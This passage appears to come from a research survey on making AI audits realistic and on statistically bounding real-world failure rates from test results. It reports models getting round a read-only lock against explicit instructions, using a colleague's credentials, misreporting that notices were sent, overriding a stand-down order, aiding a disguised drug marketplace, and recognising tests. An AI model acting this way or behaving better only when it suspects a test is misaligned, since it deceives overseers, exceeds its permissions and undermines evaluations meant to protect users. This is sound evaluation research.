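| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

Every rate rose but stayed far below 50%, and Opus 4.8 still identified the audit in 93% of pairs after critique refinement. Of the harness gains, only those for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were statistically significant. Using both methods together gave the highest win rate on coding seeds for each of the five targets, and GPT-5.5 reached 9%.

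Each target judged its own audits, so a low rate may mean that the audits were poor or that the target was good at spotting them. The rows therefore do not rank the audits by realism.

Because the target acts as critic, selector and judge, the method might only make scenarios look real to that one model. Ahlqvist and colleagues checked this on the coding seeds by having GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 judge each other's audits, and both methods still helped. They also had a person rate written signs of awareness without knowing which method had produced each transcript. Over 52 pairs of audits, the person rated awareness lower with critique refinement in 31 and higher in 4.

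A model could still deliberately spoil its own test by giving bad advice. Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign of this, but they didn't investigate it in depth.

Critique refinement takes a lot of computing time, which an evaluator could use for longer audits instead. Ahlqvist and colleagues tested this by giving the ordinary auditor 235 turns rather than 30 and letting it rewind and try again. For Sonnet 4.6, the most realistic branch of each long audit had an average win rate of 18%, compared with 28% for critique refinement on the same seeds. Picking the worst branch of each long audit did reveal more bad behaviour, but many branches had drifted from the seed. Among those that hadn't, the long audits' advantage for Sonnet 4.6 almost disappeared.

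### Situations that look like tests

Adding real material helps much less when the situation itself is suspicious. In an audit by Kissane and colleagues, a coding agent learns that a script it can edit will soon shut it down and replace it with a newer model. Even with the library of real material, the win rate was near 0%. A more detailed and plausible version of the story raised it to 15.0%, and adding the library to that version raised it only to 19.3%.

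Chat audits have a similar problem. In *tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little* (2026), a companion to Kissane and colleagues' study, the auditor was given a tool that imitates the messages of real WildChat users. The win rate for the first message alone rose from 23% to 47%, close to the 50% expected if the judge were guessing, but whole audits became no more realistic. The judge flagged unrealistic user behaviour in 7% of cases, down from 21%, but still flagged harmful subject matter and stories that unfolded too neatly, such as a user in crisis escalating step by step.

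The neat stories can probably be fixed, since the judge rarely flagged them in real chats. The harmful subject matter is a harder problem because the judge marks it as unrealistic in real chats too. When Kissane and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 compare real transcripts with each other, it consistently rated the harmful WildChat conversations as the least realistic.

Souly and colleagues argue that a model's behaviour in a test can still represent its behaviour in use despite this kind of suspicion, if the model would be just as suspicious of the same request from a real user. That is right, but few models have had a real chance to stop their own replacement, so there are few real cases to compare with the test. An evaluator also can't remove the shutdown to make the scenario less suspicious, because the test is meant to measure how the model responds to it.

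The environment still matters too. Ahlqvist and colleagues took the first user message from each of 50 real Claude Code sessions, used Petri to re-create the rest, and compared each re-creation with the original. Although the tasks were ordinary and the same in both versions, neither method alone got Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8 above 20%. Souly and colleagues had come much closer to 50% in a similar experiment. Their judges were older models, so the difference may be due to newer judges being better at detection, though the two teams also used different sessions and tools.

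### Continuing a real session

An auditor can avoid inventing most of the environment by starting partway through a real session. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) uses 100 Claude Code sessions from SWE-Chat, a public collection of real coding work. A model picks a natural stopping point in each session. The auditor then takes over as the user and supplies the tool results, steering towards a chosen situation for up to three exchanges. This resembles deployment simulation, but the auditor decides what happens next, so the results can't be used to estimate how often users will cause that situation.

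In a sample of 90 audits that continued real sessions, the win rate against a reference set was 42%. The real sessions themselves scored 43% against the same set, and ordinary Petri audits of the same situations scored 29%. A rate below 50% therefore doesn't always indicate a fake, because real sessions can also score below 50% if they look less typical than the reference set.

This result is tentative because the 90 audits came from only ten sessions and the judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, may not be very good at spotting tests. It chose ordinary Petri audits over real sessions 29% of the time, whereas the four judges in Ahlqvist and colleagues' main experiment did so at most 14% of the time. A stronger judge might have found a gap between the continuations and the real sessions.

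The audits still found differences between models. In one situation, the agent had to edit a file that turned out to be read-only. Each of the three models got round the lock in 87 to 94 of 100 audits. When the project's instructions explicitly prohibited this, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro never did it, but Kimi K3 still did in 13 of 100.

Another scenario tested whether the agent would use a colleague's login details, left in a nearby file, after its own login failed. The models did so in only 1 to 6 of 100 audits. But in some of the other audits, the agent never ran a command that would have revealed the file, because the auditor had instructions to observe and not to push. The low rate is therefore partly due to agents not finding the login details. Anthropic had noticed the same thing in Petri 2.0, where some models took fewer drastic actions partly because they overlooked the subtler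 bait.

### What realistic audits elicit

Making an audit more realistic can also keep it from testing what it was meant to test. Ordinary conversation is the most realistic kind, so an auditor that keeps making its moves more natural may never reach the test. Ahlqvist and colleagues scored how faithfully each audit followed its seed, from 0 to 1. Critique refinement lowered this score from 0.88 to 0.73 for GPT-5.5 and by a modest amount for the other targets.

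GPT-5.5's advice to the auditor caused this drift. Only about 9% of its critiques mentioned the specific aim of the seed, compared with 49% of Opus 4.8's. When Opus 4.8 wrote the critiques instead, the audits of GPT-5.5 stayed on topic. The drift doesn't fully explain the gains in realism, which also appeared on seeds where the audit followed its instructions about as well as before.

The audits also elicited different behaviour. Scores for concerning behaviour rose for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and fell for GPT-5.5. The three increases could mean that those models had been behaving well because they suspected a test, but they could also result from changes in the audits' content. Critique refinement made the audits more realistic, but it also made harmful requests less blunt, reduced the pressure users applied, and made the stories longer and slower. These changes were much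 the same for every target Ahlqvist and colleagues analysed, but the targets had different weaknesses, so the same changes could have raised some scores and lowered others.

Sonnet 4.6 was more likely to go along with harm that looked like routine business. In one audit, it acted as the shopping assistant for a drug marketplace on the dark web. In the standard version, the system prompt openly described the marketplace this way and the user asked directly for MDMA. Sonnet 4.6 refused nine times. In the refined version, the marketplace looked like an ordinary shop, and the customer wanted sellers with good reviews after a bad experience with a scammer. Sonnet 4.6 searched the listings and produced a ranked table of sellers, and only recognized the problem a turn later. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 refused in both versions.

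Opus 4.8 misreported its work more often in the longer audits than in the standard ones. For instance, it told a director it had sent a notice to two people, although it had no email tool and had only written a file. The standard audits were too short and had too few tools for this to come up.

GPT-5.5's worst behaviour in the standard audits was drastic action under pressure. In one audit, it was monitoring emissions at a power station and found that the operator was reporting false figures. It alerted the regulator, obeyed an order to stand down, and then overrode that order when it learned that another false report was about to go out. In the refined version of the scenario, nobody ordered it to stand down, emissions had stayed within limits, and the manager was available. GPT-5.5 raised one alert through the proper channel and left the decision to management.

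GPT-5.5 never faced the moment that had triggered its earlier behaviour, so the apparent improvement may not mean that it behaves better. Sonnet 4.6's refined audit of the same seed did build up to a crisis, and Sonnet 4.6 alerted the regulator. Because each target's advice shapes its own audit, two models can get rather different tests from the same seed. This weakens one of Petri's main uses, comparing models on the same seeds. An evaluator could avoid the problem by refining a set of scenarios once and giving exactly the same ones to every model.

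Removing a model's suspicion that a scenario is fake can raise or lower the measured rate of misbehaviour. A model that has guessed the purpose of a test may hold back, while one that thinks a server is fake may attack it more readily. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, most of the models considered, in a majority of their runs, whether services such as GitHub were simulated. A more convincing simulation could therefore produce a lower but more accurate rate of misbehaviour.

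### How far to trust the realism win rate

The order in which a judge sees the two transcripts can matter more than their content. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 picked an audit as the more realistic transcript 30 to 43 percentage points more often when the audit came second. For Opus 4.5, the difference was 7 to 9 points. If a judge prefers the audit 20% of the time when it comes first and 60% when it comes second, an evaluator can report anything from 20% to 60% by choosing the order. Showing each pair in both orders gives 40%, which at least doesn't depend on that choice. Ahlqvist and colleagues balanced the order this way.

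Even when the order is balanced, the judges' choices between paired transcripts disagree with their ratings of single transcripts. In the same experiment, the judges also read each transcript alone and rated its realism from 0 to 10. No audit had a higher average rating than any real transcript, so these ratings predict a win rate of 0%. In the balanced pairs, however, Opus 4.5 preferred the audit in 4.4–7% of cases, and Sonnet 4.5 did so in 28–45%. This is odd, because one would expect a side-by-side comparison to make the audit easier to spot. It suggests that a respectable win rate, at least with Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, doesn't mean that the audit would fool the model when read alone. The experiment used only ten audits and ten real chats, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

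Small reference sets are common. Kissane and colleagues used sets of 25 and 30 real transcripts, Lim and Neo used 30, and Ahlqvist and colleagues used 40 for their main results. Running more audits can't correct for an unusual reference set, because every audit is compared with the same few real transcripts. Kissane's own coding sessions were mostly low-stakes, so a judge could do well just by picking the more dramatic transcript of each pair. Kissane and colleagues included harmful and vulnerable WildChat conversations in their second set, which makes that shortcut less useful.

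The win rate may not measure a single quality. In re-creations of ordinary coding tasks with Opus 4.7 as the target, the judge preferred audits in the harness to standard ones 59.2% of the time. But when each kind was compared with real sessions, the standard audits won slightly more often, 15.8% of the time against 13.6%. That gap is small, but Ahlqvist and colleagues also found individual tasks where the judge's preferences clearly formed a cycle.

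Even so, the win rate is worth keeping, because the alternatives also have faults. Written remarks about being tested miss any suspicion that a model doesn't state. Ratings of single transcripts bunch around a few values, and Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently rated real sessions as tests. The win rate changes more smoothly, so an evaluator can use it to see whether an adjustment has helped. It is most informative when the evaluator also uses the same judge to score real transcripts of similar situations, as Lim and Neo did with their source sessions.

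Kissane and colleagues' library improved all three measures. The harness alone raised the win rate for every target on the coding seeds but left written awareness, the models' tendency to remark that they were in a test, roughly unchanged. An evaluator who looked only at the win rate would have missed this. Adding critique refinement to the harness cut Opus 4.7's awareness score from 0.31 to 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1.

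## How can test results be turned into a bound on behaviour in use?

Even a very realistic test measures the failure rate on the evaluator's mix of situations, and users will bring a different mix. Statisticians have studied this problem for decades, mostly to predict how well a classifier trained on one kind of data will do on another. Their methods can use test results to estimate the failure rate in use, and sometimes to put an upper limit on it. For rare failures, these limits are usually too loose to help much unless the test includes real traffic.

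### Two averages of one function

Call everything a model has in front of it when it acts the context, x. This includes the system prompt, the messages so far and any tool results. Let b(x) be the chance that the model misbehaves in that context. If the test presents each context with probability P(x), and real use presents it with probability Q(x), then

test rate = Σ P(x) b(x)

real rate = Σ Q(x) b(x)

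and the transfer gap is the difference between the two sums. The same function b appears in both because the model has nothing except its context from which to infer where it is. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, builds on the same idea: whether a model is in a test or in use can affect its actions only through what it observes.

This holds only if the same system runs in testing and in use. A difference that doesn't appear in the model's input, such as different software for generating its replies, changes b itself. Williams and colleagues suspect that such a difference caused their poor forecast for calculator hacking, and comparing P with Q would not have revealed it.

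If b is the same, an evaluator can rewrite the real rate as an average over the test:

real rate = Σ P(x) × [Q(x) / P(x)] × b(x)

Each test result then gets the weight w(x) = Q(x)/P(x), which is large for contexts that are more common in use than in the test. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) uses the same reweighting to carry results from one population to another. Statisticians call this situation covariate shift, meaning that the mix of inputs changes but the response to each input stays the same. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) describes it as a variant of sample selection bias, which Heckman studied in 1979. Causal inference has a broader version called transportability, which covers questions such as whether a drug trial's result would hold in another country.

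Suppose a test consists of 1,000 coding sessions. In 500 of them the agent lacks a permission it needs, and it misbehaves in 50. The other 500 are routine, and it misbehaves in one. The test rate is therefore 5.1%. In real use, only 2% of sessions involve a missing permission, so the weights are 0.02/0.5 = 0.04 for those sessions and 0.98/0.5 = 1.96 for routine ones. The reweighted rate is

(0.5 × 0.04 × 10%) + (0.5 × 1.96 × 0.2%) = 0.396%

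or 396 failures per 100,000 sessions. Almost half of these come from the one failure in a routine session. If the agent had misbehaved in two routine sessions, the estimate would have been 592.

Large weights make an estimate noisy. The effective sample size is roughly the number of real sessions that would be as informative as the n weighted ones from the test:

effective sample size ≈ n / (average of w² over the test)

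This approximation assumes that outcomes vary about equally in every context (own derivation). The average of w² equals the average of Q/P over real use, which *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2012) uses to measure how far apart two distributions are. In the example, this average is 1.92, so the 1,000 test sessions are about as informative as 520 real ones. If only 20 of the test sessions had been routine, the 1,000 would have been about as informative as 21 real ones. The approximation underestimates how informative the test is if most failures occur in contexts that the test oversamples, which is why evaluators sometimes oversample dangerous cases on purpose.

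Finding the weights is the hard part, because nobody knows the probability of a particular 40-message conversation. An evaluator can sort contexts into types and count each type, as in the example, but must then assume that a missing permission affects the agent in the same way in the test as in use.

The alternative is to train a classifier on equal numbers of test and real contexts. If it correctly gives a context a probability c of being real, that context's weight is c/(1 − c), by Bayes' rule (own derivation). A test context with a 1% chance of being real gets a weight of about 0.01. If the classifier separates the two sets almost perfectly, nearly every test context gets a weight close to zero, and a few unusual ones determine the estimate.

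### Real use that the test never reaches

Reweighting fails completely for contexts that occur in use but never in the test, because P(x) is zero and the weight would be infinite. Angelopoulos and colleagues' method excludes this case by assumption. Let u be the share of real use that has no counterpart in the test. Then

real rate = (1 − u) × (rate where test and use overlap) + u × (rate elsewhere)

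The test does not measure the failure rate in u, the share of real use it leaves out. That rate could be anything from 0 to 100%, so the evaluator knows the overall real rate only to within u (own derivation). Suppose a test covers 99% of real use, and the reweighted rate there is 20 failures per 100,000 sessions. The overall real rate is then between 19.8 and 1,019.8 per 100,000. Repeating the same test would not narrow that range, because the other 1% of use would remain untested.

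*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) contains a general version of this argument. If two models behave identically in every context a test can produce but differently elsewhere, the test will give the same results for both, so no analysis of those results can show which model the evaluator has. The paper's theorem establishes that such pairs can exist if the set of possible models is rich enough. It doesn't establish that they are likely, and the paper doesn't present it as a universal impossibility result.

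Taken literally, u is close to 1 for nearly every test, since hardly any real conversation appears in a test word for word. Tests are still informative, because a model that gives a safe answer to a question about mixing bleach and vinegar will probably also do so if the user misspells "vinegar". Every estimate based on reweighting relies on a similar assumption about which contexts are alike. The assumption is usually reasonable for small changes of wording, but much less so for a model that reacts to signs of a test.

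### Test awareness as a jump in behaviour

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the function b is low in contexts with signs of a test and high in similar contexts without them. Most test contexts lie on one side of this jump and most real ones on the other, so the evaluator has the least data where behaviour changes most sharply.

Sorting contexts into types and weighting each type by its share of real use may still give the wrong rate. Suppose an agent deletes files without permission in 3% of real clean-up tasks, but in only 0.1% of the clean-up tasks in a test, because the test's file names look invented. An evaluator can weight clean-up tasks correctly and still get a rate for them that is 30 times too low. The evaluator can't correct this by reweighting the same tests, and needs to add some with realistic file names.

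If a test context is identical to a real one, any difference in the model's behaviour between the two is due to chance. This is the main statistical argument for replaying recorded prefixes, and it applies to the extent that the prefixes and tools match those in real use.

Santos-Grueiro derives a limit on the gap from how much information the context carries about whether the model is in a test. For a loss between 0 and 1, the limit is

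gap ≤ √(2I)

where I is the mutual information, in natural units, between the context and the setting. If the context carries no information about the setting, I is zero and so is the gap. (The theorem allows the loss to depend on the setting, but the proof works only if the same behaviour counts as equally bad in both.) With equal numbers of test and real contexts, perfect recognition makes the limit about 1.18, which is no limit at all on a difference between two rates. Santos-Grueiro notes that I is generally too hard to calculate for long interactions, so the formula is more useful for explaining the problem than for calculating a bound.

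### Distance and detection

A more direct limit uses the total variation distance between P and Q, written d. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same set of contexts. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. If 90% of test contexts mention a deadline and only 30% of real ones do, d is at least 0.6.

The gap between the two rates is

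real rate − test rate = Σ [Q(x) − P(x)] b(x)

Since b is between 0 and 1, this sum is largest when the model always misbehaves in contexts that are more common in use than in the tests and never misbehaves in the others. The sum then equals d. The same argument applies if the model misbehaves more often in the tests than in use, so the gap can't exceed d in either case.

Ben-David and colleagues proved a result of this kind for classifiers. They defined the distance as twice d, which makes their limit looser. In *Lecture 2*, Tian (2024) gives a short proof that uses d itself. Both versions include an extra term for cases where the correct answer to the same input differs between the two settings. An AI evaluation would need a similar term for any change in b.

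Detectors give a way to find out how large d must be. A detector flags some set of contexts as tests, and by the definition of d, the share of tests it flags can exceed the share of real contexts it flags by at most d. *Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025) states this relation for detectors of AI-generated images:

true-positive rate ≤ false-positive rate + d

The AUROC is the area under the curve of true-positive rates against false-positive rates. The highest curve that the relation allows starts at d, rises in a straight line and reaches 1 when the false-positive rate is 1 − d. The area under it has three parts, a calculation that *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors* (2023) sets out step by step:

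AUROC ≤ (1 − d)²/2 + d(1 − d) + d = 1/2 + d − d²/2

*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) uses this to argue that detecting AI-written text becomes harder as it comes to resemble human writing. The theorem holds for any two distributions, so it also applies to tests and real use. Rearranging it gives the smallest distance consistent with a detector's score (own derivation):

d ≥ 1 − √(2 × (1 − AUROC))

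The best model in Li and colleagues' benchmark had an AUROC of 0.89, which implies a d of at least 0.53. So if a model misbehaves in 1% of such tests, the distance bound can't rule out a real rate of 54%. That is nearly an empty statement. (Li and colleagues' collection mixes many sources, and a particular test may be closer to its own deployment.)

A single threshold can give a stronger result than the AUROC formula. GPT-5.2 flagged at least 98.9% of standard tests and 5.38% of real conversations, so d is at least 0.93.

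But the formula gives only a minimum for d, so a poor detector score doesn't show that d is small. GPT-5.2 classified replayed and real conversations as tests at almost the same rate, which means only that d is at least about 0.003. A better detector might find a difference that GPT-5.2 missed.

One of Santos-Grueiro's experiments shows how this can happen. Santos-Grueiro trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, so that a probe could not tell from its activations whether the prompt presented the user as a scientist or a flat-Earther. As the training pressure increased, the probe's accuracy fell to about chance, but the model still agreed with the flat-Earther's false claim. The model stopped agreeing only at about twice that pressure. Until then, it was evidently still using information that the probe could not find. The setup was artificial, but the result is a good reason not to treat a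 detector's failure to find a difference as a guarantee that the model isn't using one.

Ben-David and colleagues point out that, in general, nobody can accurately estimate this distance from samples without knowing more about the distributions. They also consider it too strict, because it allows for failures in any set of contexts, however strange. They therefore consider only sets that a limited family of classifiers can pick out. An evaluator can estimate this smaller distance by training such a classifier to separate test data from real data. The bound then applies only to failures that follow a similarly simple pattern, and there is little reason to expect a large language model's failures to do so.

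Simulated tool replies become easier to tell from real ones as a session gets longer. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows that a small difference per sample adds up when a detector sees many independent samples. By that argument, if each simulated reply differs from real ones by a distance of 0.1, the distance over 500 replies is at least 0.83 (own calculation). Replies within one session aren't independent, so the figure is only illustrative, but it suggests that simulating a long agent session requires much more accurate simulated tools than simulating a short one.

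### Rare failures need a limit on ratios

Suppose a test is so realistic that d is only 0.01, which would be very hard to achieve. The bound would still be too loose to be useful for a failure that occurs 10 times per 100,000 turns in the test. A distance of 0.01 allows a gap of 1,000 per 100,000, so the real rate could be anywhere from 0 to 1,010 per 100,000. Because d limits only the absolute difference between the two rates, the real rate of a rare failure could be many times its test rate.

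What the evaluator needs is a limit on the ratio Q(x)/P(x). If no context is more than M times as common in use as in the test, then Q(x) ≤ M × P(x) for every x, and

real rate = Σ Q(x) b(x) ≤ M × Σ P(x) b(x) = M × test rate

If M = 3 and the model fails in the test at a rate of 10 per 100,000, its failure rate in real use is at most 30 per 100,000. This bound is a limiting case of a more general result by Mansour and colleagues, who also prove that such bounds are close to the best possible. The worst case occurs when users bring up the situations that make the model fail about M times as often as the test does.

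A limit on the average ratio is not enough. If the average of Q/P over real use is A, Mansour and colleagues' result gives

real rate ≤ √(A × test rate)

Even if the test matches real use perfectly (A = 1), a test rate of 10 per 100,000 gives a limit of 1,000 per 100,000 (own calculation). Other versions of the formula give more weight to the largest ratios and come closer to the simple limit that uses M.

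A scripted test full of difficult situations therefore gives no upper limit on failures in ordinary use if ordinary situations never occur in the test, because M is then infinite. The evaluator can assume that a model behaves at least as well in ordinary situations as in difficult ones. This extra assumption about the model is often plausible, but calculator hacking shows that odd failures can turn up in mundane requests.

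An evaluator can keep M finite by including real traffic. If a fifth of the contexts in a test are a random sample of real use, no real context can be more than five times as common in use as in the test, so M is at most 5 (own derivation). Every weight is then also at most 5, and the effective sample size is at least a fifth of the total. The scripted part doesn't tighten the upper limit, because counting failures in the real fifth alone would give an equally good one on average. But the evaluator can add difficult scenarios without making the weights very large.

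The sample must come from past traffic, so the evaluator also has to assume a limit on how much traffic can change. If no kind of request becomes more than three times as common after the release, replaying past traffic gives M = 3. The GPT-5.4 study gives some support for a small M, since using the older model's prefixes never changed a forecast by more than about 2.5×. But that result comes from one release and from 20 average rates, which can hide a much larger change in one kind of request. If a new model lets people do something for the first time, M is again infinite.

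### Calibration on past models

An evaluator who can't compare P with Q directly can look at how test scores and real rates went together for earlier models. Williams and colleagues did this with OpenAI's difficult prompts. For each category of disallowed content, they fitted the line

log(real rate) = α × log(share of unsafe answers on the prompts) + β

to three earlier models, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They then put GPT-5.4's score into the equation to forecast its real rate. The slope, α, captures how strongly the real rate has followed the test score. If α is 1, halving the score halves the forecast, and if it is 0, the score makes no difference.

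This method would work even if the test had no overlap with real use, as long as the relationship between test scores and real rates stayed the same from one model to the next. The figures for help with non-violent wrongdoing, such as fraud, show how badly the method can fail.

| Model | Unsafe answers on difficult prompts | Rate in use, per 100,000 turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11.4% | 31.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 16.3% | 23.6 |
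| GPT-5.2 | 7.7% | 13.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | forecast 0.7, actual 11.4 |

GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe answers to the prompts, and its forecast was 16 times too low. The earlier scores ranged from 7.7% to 16.3%, so nobody had checked the relationship near zero. Zero also has no logarithm, so Williams and colleagues counted zero failures as half a failure. This is a standard correction, but here it made the forecast depend on the number of prompts as well as on the model. With this category's slope of about 0.8 (own calculation from the published rates), a set of prompts ten times as large, again with no unsafe answers, would have produced a forecast of about 0.1 per 100,000.

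Three past models are also far too few to fit a reliable slope. For sexual content and help with violent wrongdoing, the fitted slope is negative, presumably because of noise, so a worse score on the prompts leads to a forecast of fewer failures in use (own calculation). For extremism, the zero scores left almost nothing to estimate a slope from, and the forecast was 0.1 per 100,000 against an actual rate of 4.6.

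The method did better in the other seven categories, where the forecasts were within a factor of about 2.1 of the actual rates. But an evaluator would have had little reason to expect this in advance. For non-violent wrongdoing, a conventional 95% prediction interval would run from about 1/700 of the forecast to 700 times the forecast, even for a model with a score in the middle of the past range (own calculation). The interval is so wide because fitting two parameters to three data points leaves hardly any information about the size of the errors.

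More past releases would help, and so would a common slope for several categories if the relationship between test scores and behaviour in use is similar in all of them. Neither would protect against a change in that relationship. If developers train a new model to handle the kinds of prompts in the test, or the model becomes better at recognising them, its score can improve much more than its behaviour in use. Developers can't predict this from past models, so they should be particularly suspicious of a score that suddenly drops to zero.

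### Correcting the grader's mistakes

All of these rates include the grader's mistakes. People can label turns more reliably, but they can't read hundreds of thousands of them.

Prediction-powered inference combines the two. The evaluator runs the grader on a large sample, has people check a small one, and uses the checked turns to correct the grader's total. For an average rate, Angelopoulos and colleagues' formula amounts to

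corrected rate = (grader's rate in the large sample) − (grader's rate − people's rate in the checked sample)

The second part, the correction, is called the rectifier. It is positive if the grader flags too much and negative if it misses too much. The corrected estimate is right on average however bad the grader is, provided the human reviewers are right and the turns they check are a fair sample. The idea comes from survey sampling, where statisticians have long used cheap predictions to improve estimates from a small number of interviews.

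Suppose a grader reads 100,000 turns and flags 200. People check 100 of the flagged turns and find that 60 are real failures. They also check 2,000 of the 99,800 turns that the grader did not flag and find one failure. The estimate is

200 × 60/100 + 99,800 × 1/2,000 ≈ 120 + 50 = 170

The grader's total of 200 therefore included about 80 false alarms and missed about 50 real cases. In this version, people check flagged and unflagged turns separately. This is much more efficient than checking 2,100 turns at random, because a random sample of that size would contain only about four flagged turns.

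Most of the uncertainty comes from the single miss. The estimate of 120 real failures among the flagged turns is accurate to within about 20. But finding one failure in 2,000 unflagged turns is compatible with 1 to about 280 failures among all the unflagged turns, at 95% confidence (own calculation). The total could be anywhere from about 120 to about 400. Checking the other 100 flagged turns would barely narrow that range. If people instead checked 20,000 unflagged turns and found ten failures, the range for the misses would shrink to between 24 and 92. The usual interval formula assumes a bell curve and is unreliable with so few misses, so an exact method is better.

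The savings in human labour can be substantial when failures are common. In one of Angelopoulos and colleagues' examples, finding out whether more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms took 189 human labels with an image classifier's predictions and 449 without them. A bad grader can make the interval wider than human labels alone would, and *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the grader less weight when its predictions are inaccurate.

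Researchers now apply the method to language models, as in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026). *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) cites many other papers that combine a model's judgements with human feedback, and notes that most of them assume a sampling plan that doesn't depend on earlier results. A reviewer who finds a miss will naturally want to look for similar ones, and doing so breaks this assumption. If the calculation treats those extra turns as a random sample, the estimate will be too high.

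Developers can also make a grader look too good by improving its instructions on the same turns they use to correct for its errors. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that reusing data makes the errors look smaller than they are and the confidence intervals too narrow. Developers can avoid this by setting aside fresh turns for the final check.

It would be convenient to check the grader on test transcripts, where failures are plentiful, and apply the results to real use. Angelopoulos and colleagues have a method for cases where the share of failures changes but the grader treats each kind of turn as before. With failures and acceptable turns as the only two kinds, it gives

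real rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose that in tests a grader catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable turns. If it flags 200 of 100,000 real turns, correcting for both error rates gives an estimate of about 111 failures. But if real users' messier messages raise the false-alarm rate to 0.15%, the correct figure is about 56. That increase would be too small to notice in a test with a 30% failure rate, but it halves the estimate for real use, so at least some of the turns used to check the grader need to come from real traffic.

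## How can failures too rare to appear in a sample be estimated?

Suppose an evaluator replays n recorded conversations and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If 300,000 conversations contain no failures, the limit is about 1 per 100,000. To show that a failure occurs less than once in ten million conversations, the evaluator needs about 30 million conversations without a failure.

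The rule assumes that the cases are independent and that the grader catches every failure. If it catches only half, the limit doubles. False alarms are a bigger problem at these rates. A grader that wrongly flags one acceptable conversation in 100,000 would raise about 300 false alarms in 30 million conversations, compared with about three real failures at the rate in question. People would therefore have to check every flag.

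### Kinds of failure that nobody has listed

Williams and colleagues needed a similar limit for new kinds of misbehaviour. They predicted that no new kind would occur in GPT-5.4's real traffic above a certain rate, which they calculated from what they could expect their audit to find.

They assumed that the audit would find any new kind of failure that appeared at least 10 times in the sample, and that there were at most 10 new kinds. They accepted a 5% risk that at least one sufficiently common kind would appear fewer than 10 times by chance, which allows a 0.5% risk for each of the 10 kinds. A kind expected to appear 10 times on average would fall short almost half the time, so to keep the risk to about 0.5%, a kind must be common enough to appear 20 times on average. In a sample of about 700,000 turns, that is a rate of 2.86 per 100,000.

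The audit of real traffic found no new kind of misbehaviour. Its threshold is nearly seven times the limit of 0.43 per 100,000 that the rule of three would give from the same sample for a single kind of failure and a perfect grader. On a service with ten million turns a day, a new kind of misbehaviour could occur more than 280 times a day and still be below the audit's threshold. The threshold is higher before a release because the sample is smaller. With 200,000 replayed conversations, it would be about 10 per 100,000 (own calculation).

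The 5% accounts only for chance in the sampling and assumes that the audit has perfect recall, which is hard to accept. The audit has to detect ten examples among 700,000 turns without a description of them in advance, and the evidence that it can is Williams and colleagues' one retrospective success with calculator hacking. If it detects only half of new kinds of failure, the chance of missing one at the threshold is about 50%, not 0.5%.

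### Sampling more where failures are likely

Evaluators can find more failures in the same number of cases by looking where failures are more likely. In stratified sampling, they divide contexts into groups, sample the risky groups more heavily, and weight each group's failure rate by its share of real use.

Suppose that sensitive contexts make up 1% of use and that the model fails in one in 10,000 of them. A random sample of a million cases will include about 10,000 sensitive ones and, on average, one failure. If the evaluator instead spends half the sample on sensitive contexts, the expected number of failures rises to 50. That is enough to measure the rate in those contexts fairly well, and they contribute

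0.01 × 1/10,000 = 1 failure per million cases

to the overall rate.

Suppose that none of the other 500,000 cases, which are ordinary, contains a failure. By the rule of three, ordinary contexts could still fail at up to 6 per million. Because they make up 99% of use, they could contribute up to about 6 failures per million overall, several times the estimated 1 per million. A random sample with one failure would have given an upper limit of about 4.7 per million (own calculation). Oversampling has made the estimate for sensitive contexts much more precise, but the overall upper limit is slightly higher.

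The best split depends on how often failures occur in ordinary contexts, which the evaluator doesn't know. An even split is about right if the rate is one in 100 million cases, but if it is one in a million, about nine tenths of the sample should go to ordinary contexts (own calculation). An evaluator who is sure that ordinary contexts are safe can ignore them, but then the low overall failure rate is partly an assumption.

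Williams and colleagues suggest stratified sampling for future versions of deployment simulation, but it can't make up for requests missing from the old conversations.

### Extrapolating from near misses

Queries that produce no failures in a sample can still differ greatly in how likely they are to produce one. For example, a model may refuse a dangerous request 999 times and comply on the thousandth. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) take a small set of queries and measure each one's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the behaviour being studied. They use the highest values to forecast the highest value in a much larger set.

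The method first turns each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. It takes the ten highest scores and notes what share S of the queries score at least that high. It then fits a straight line,

ln S = aψ + b

and extends the line to S = 1/n, which gives a forecast for the riskiest of n queries:

ψ = −(ln n + b) / a

Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, is the reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns, and the line corresponds to one of them.

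Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, when the number of queries grows tenfold. If the straight line continues, each further tenfold increase shrinks it by a third again. The riskiest of 10,000 queries should then elicit the failure about once in 460 attempts, and the riskiest of 100,000 about once in 60 (own calculation), compared with once in 10,000 for the riskiest query in the test.

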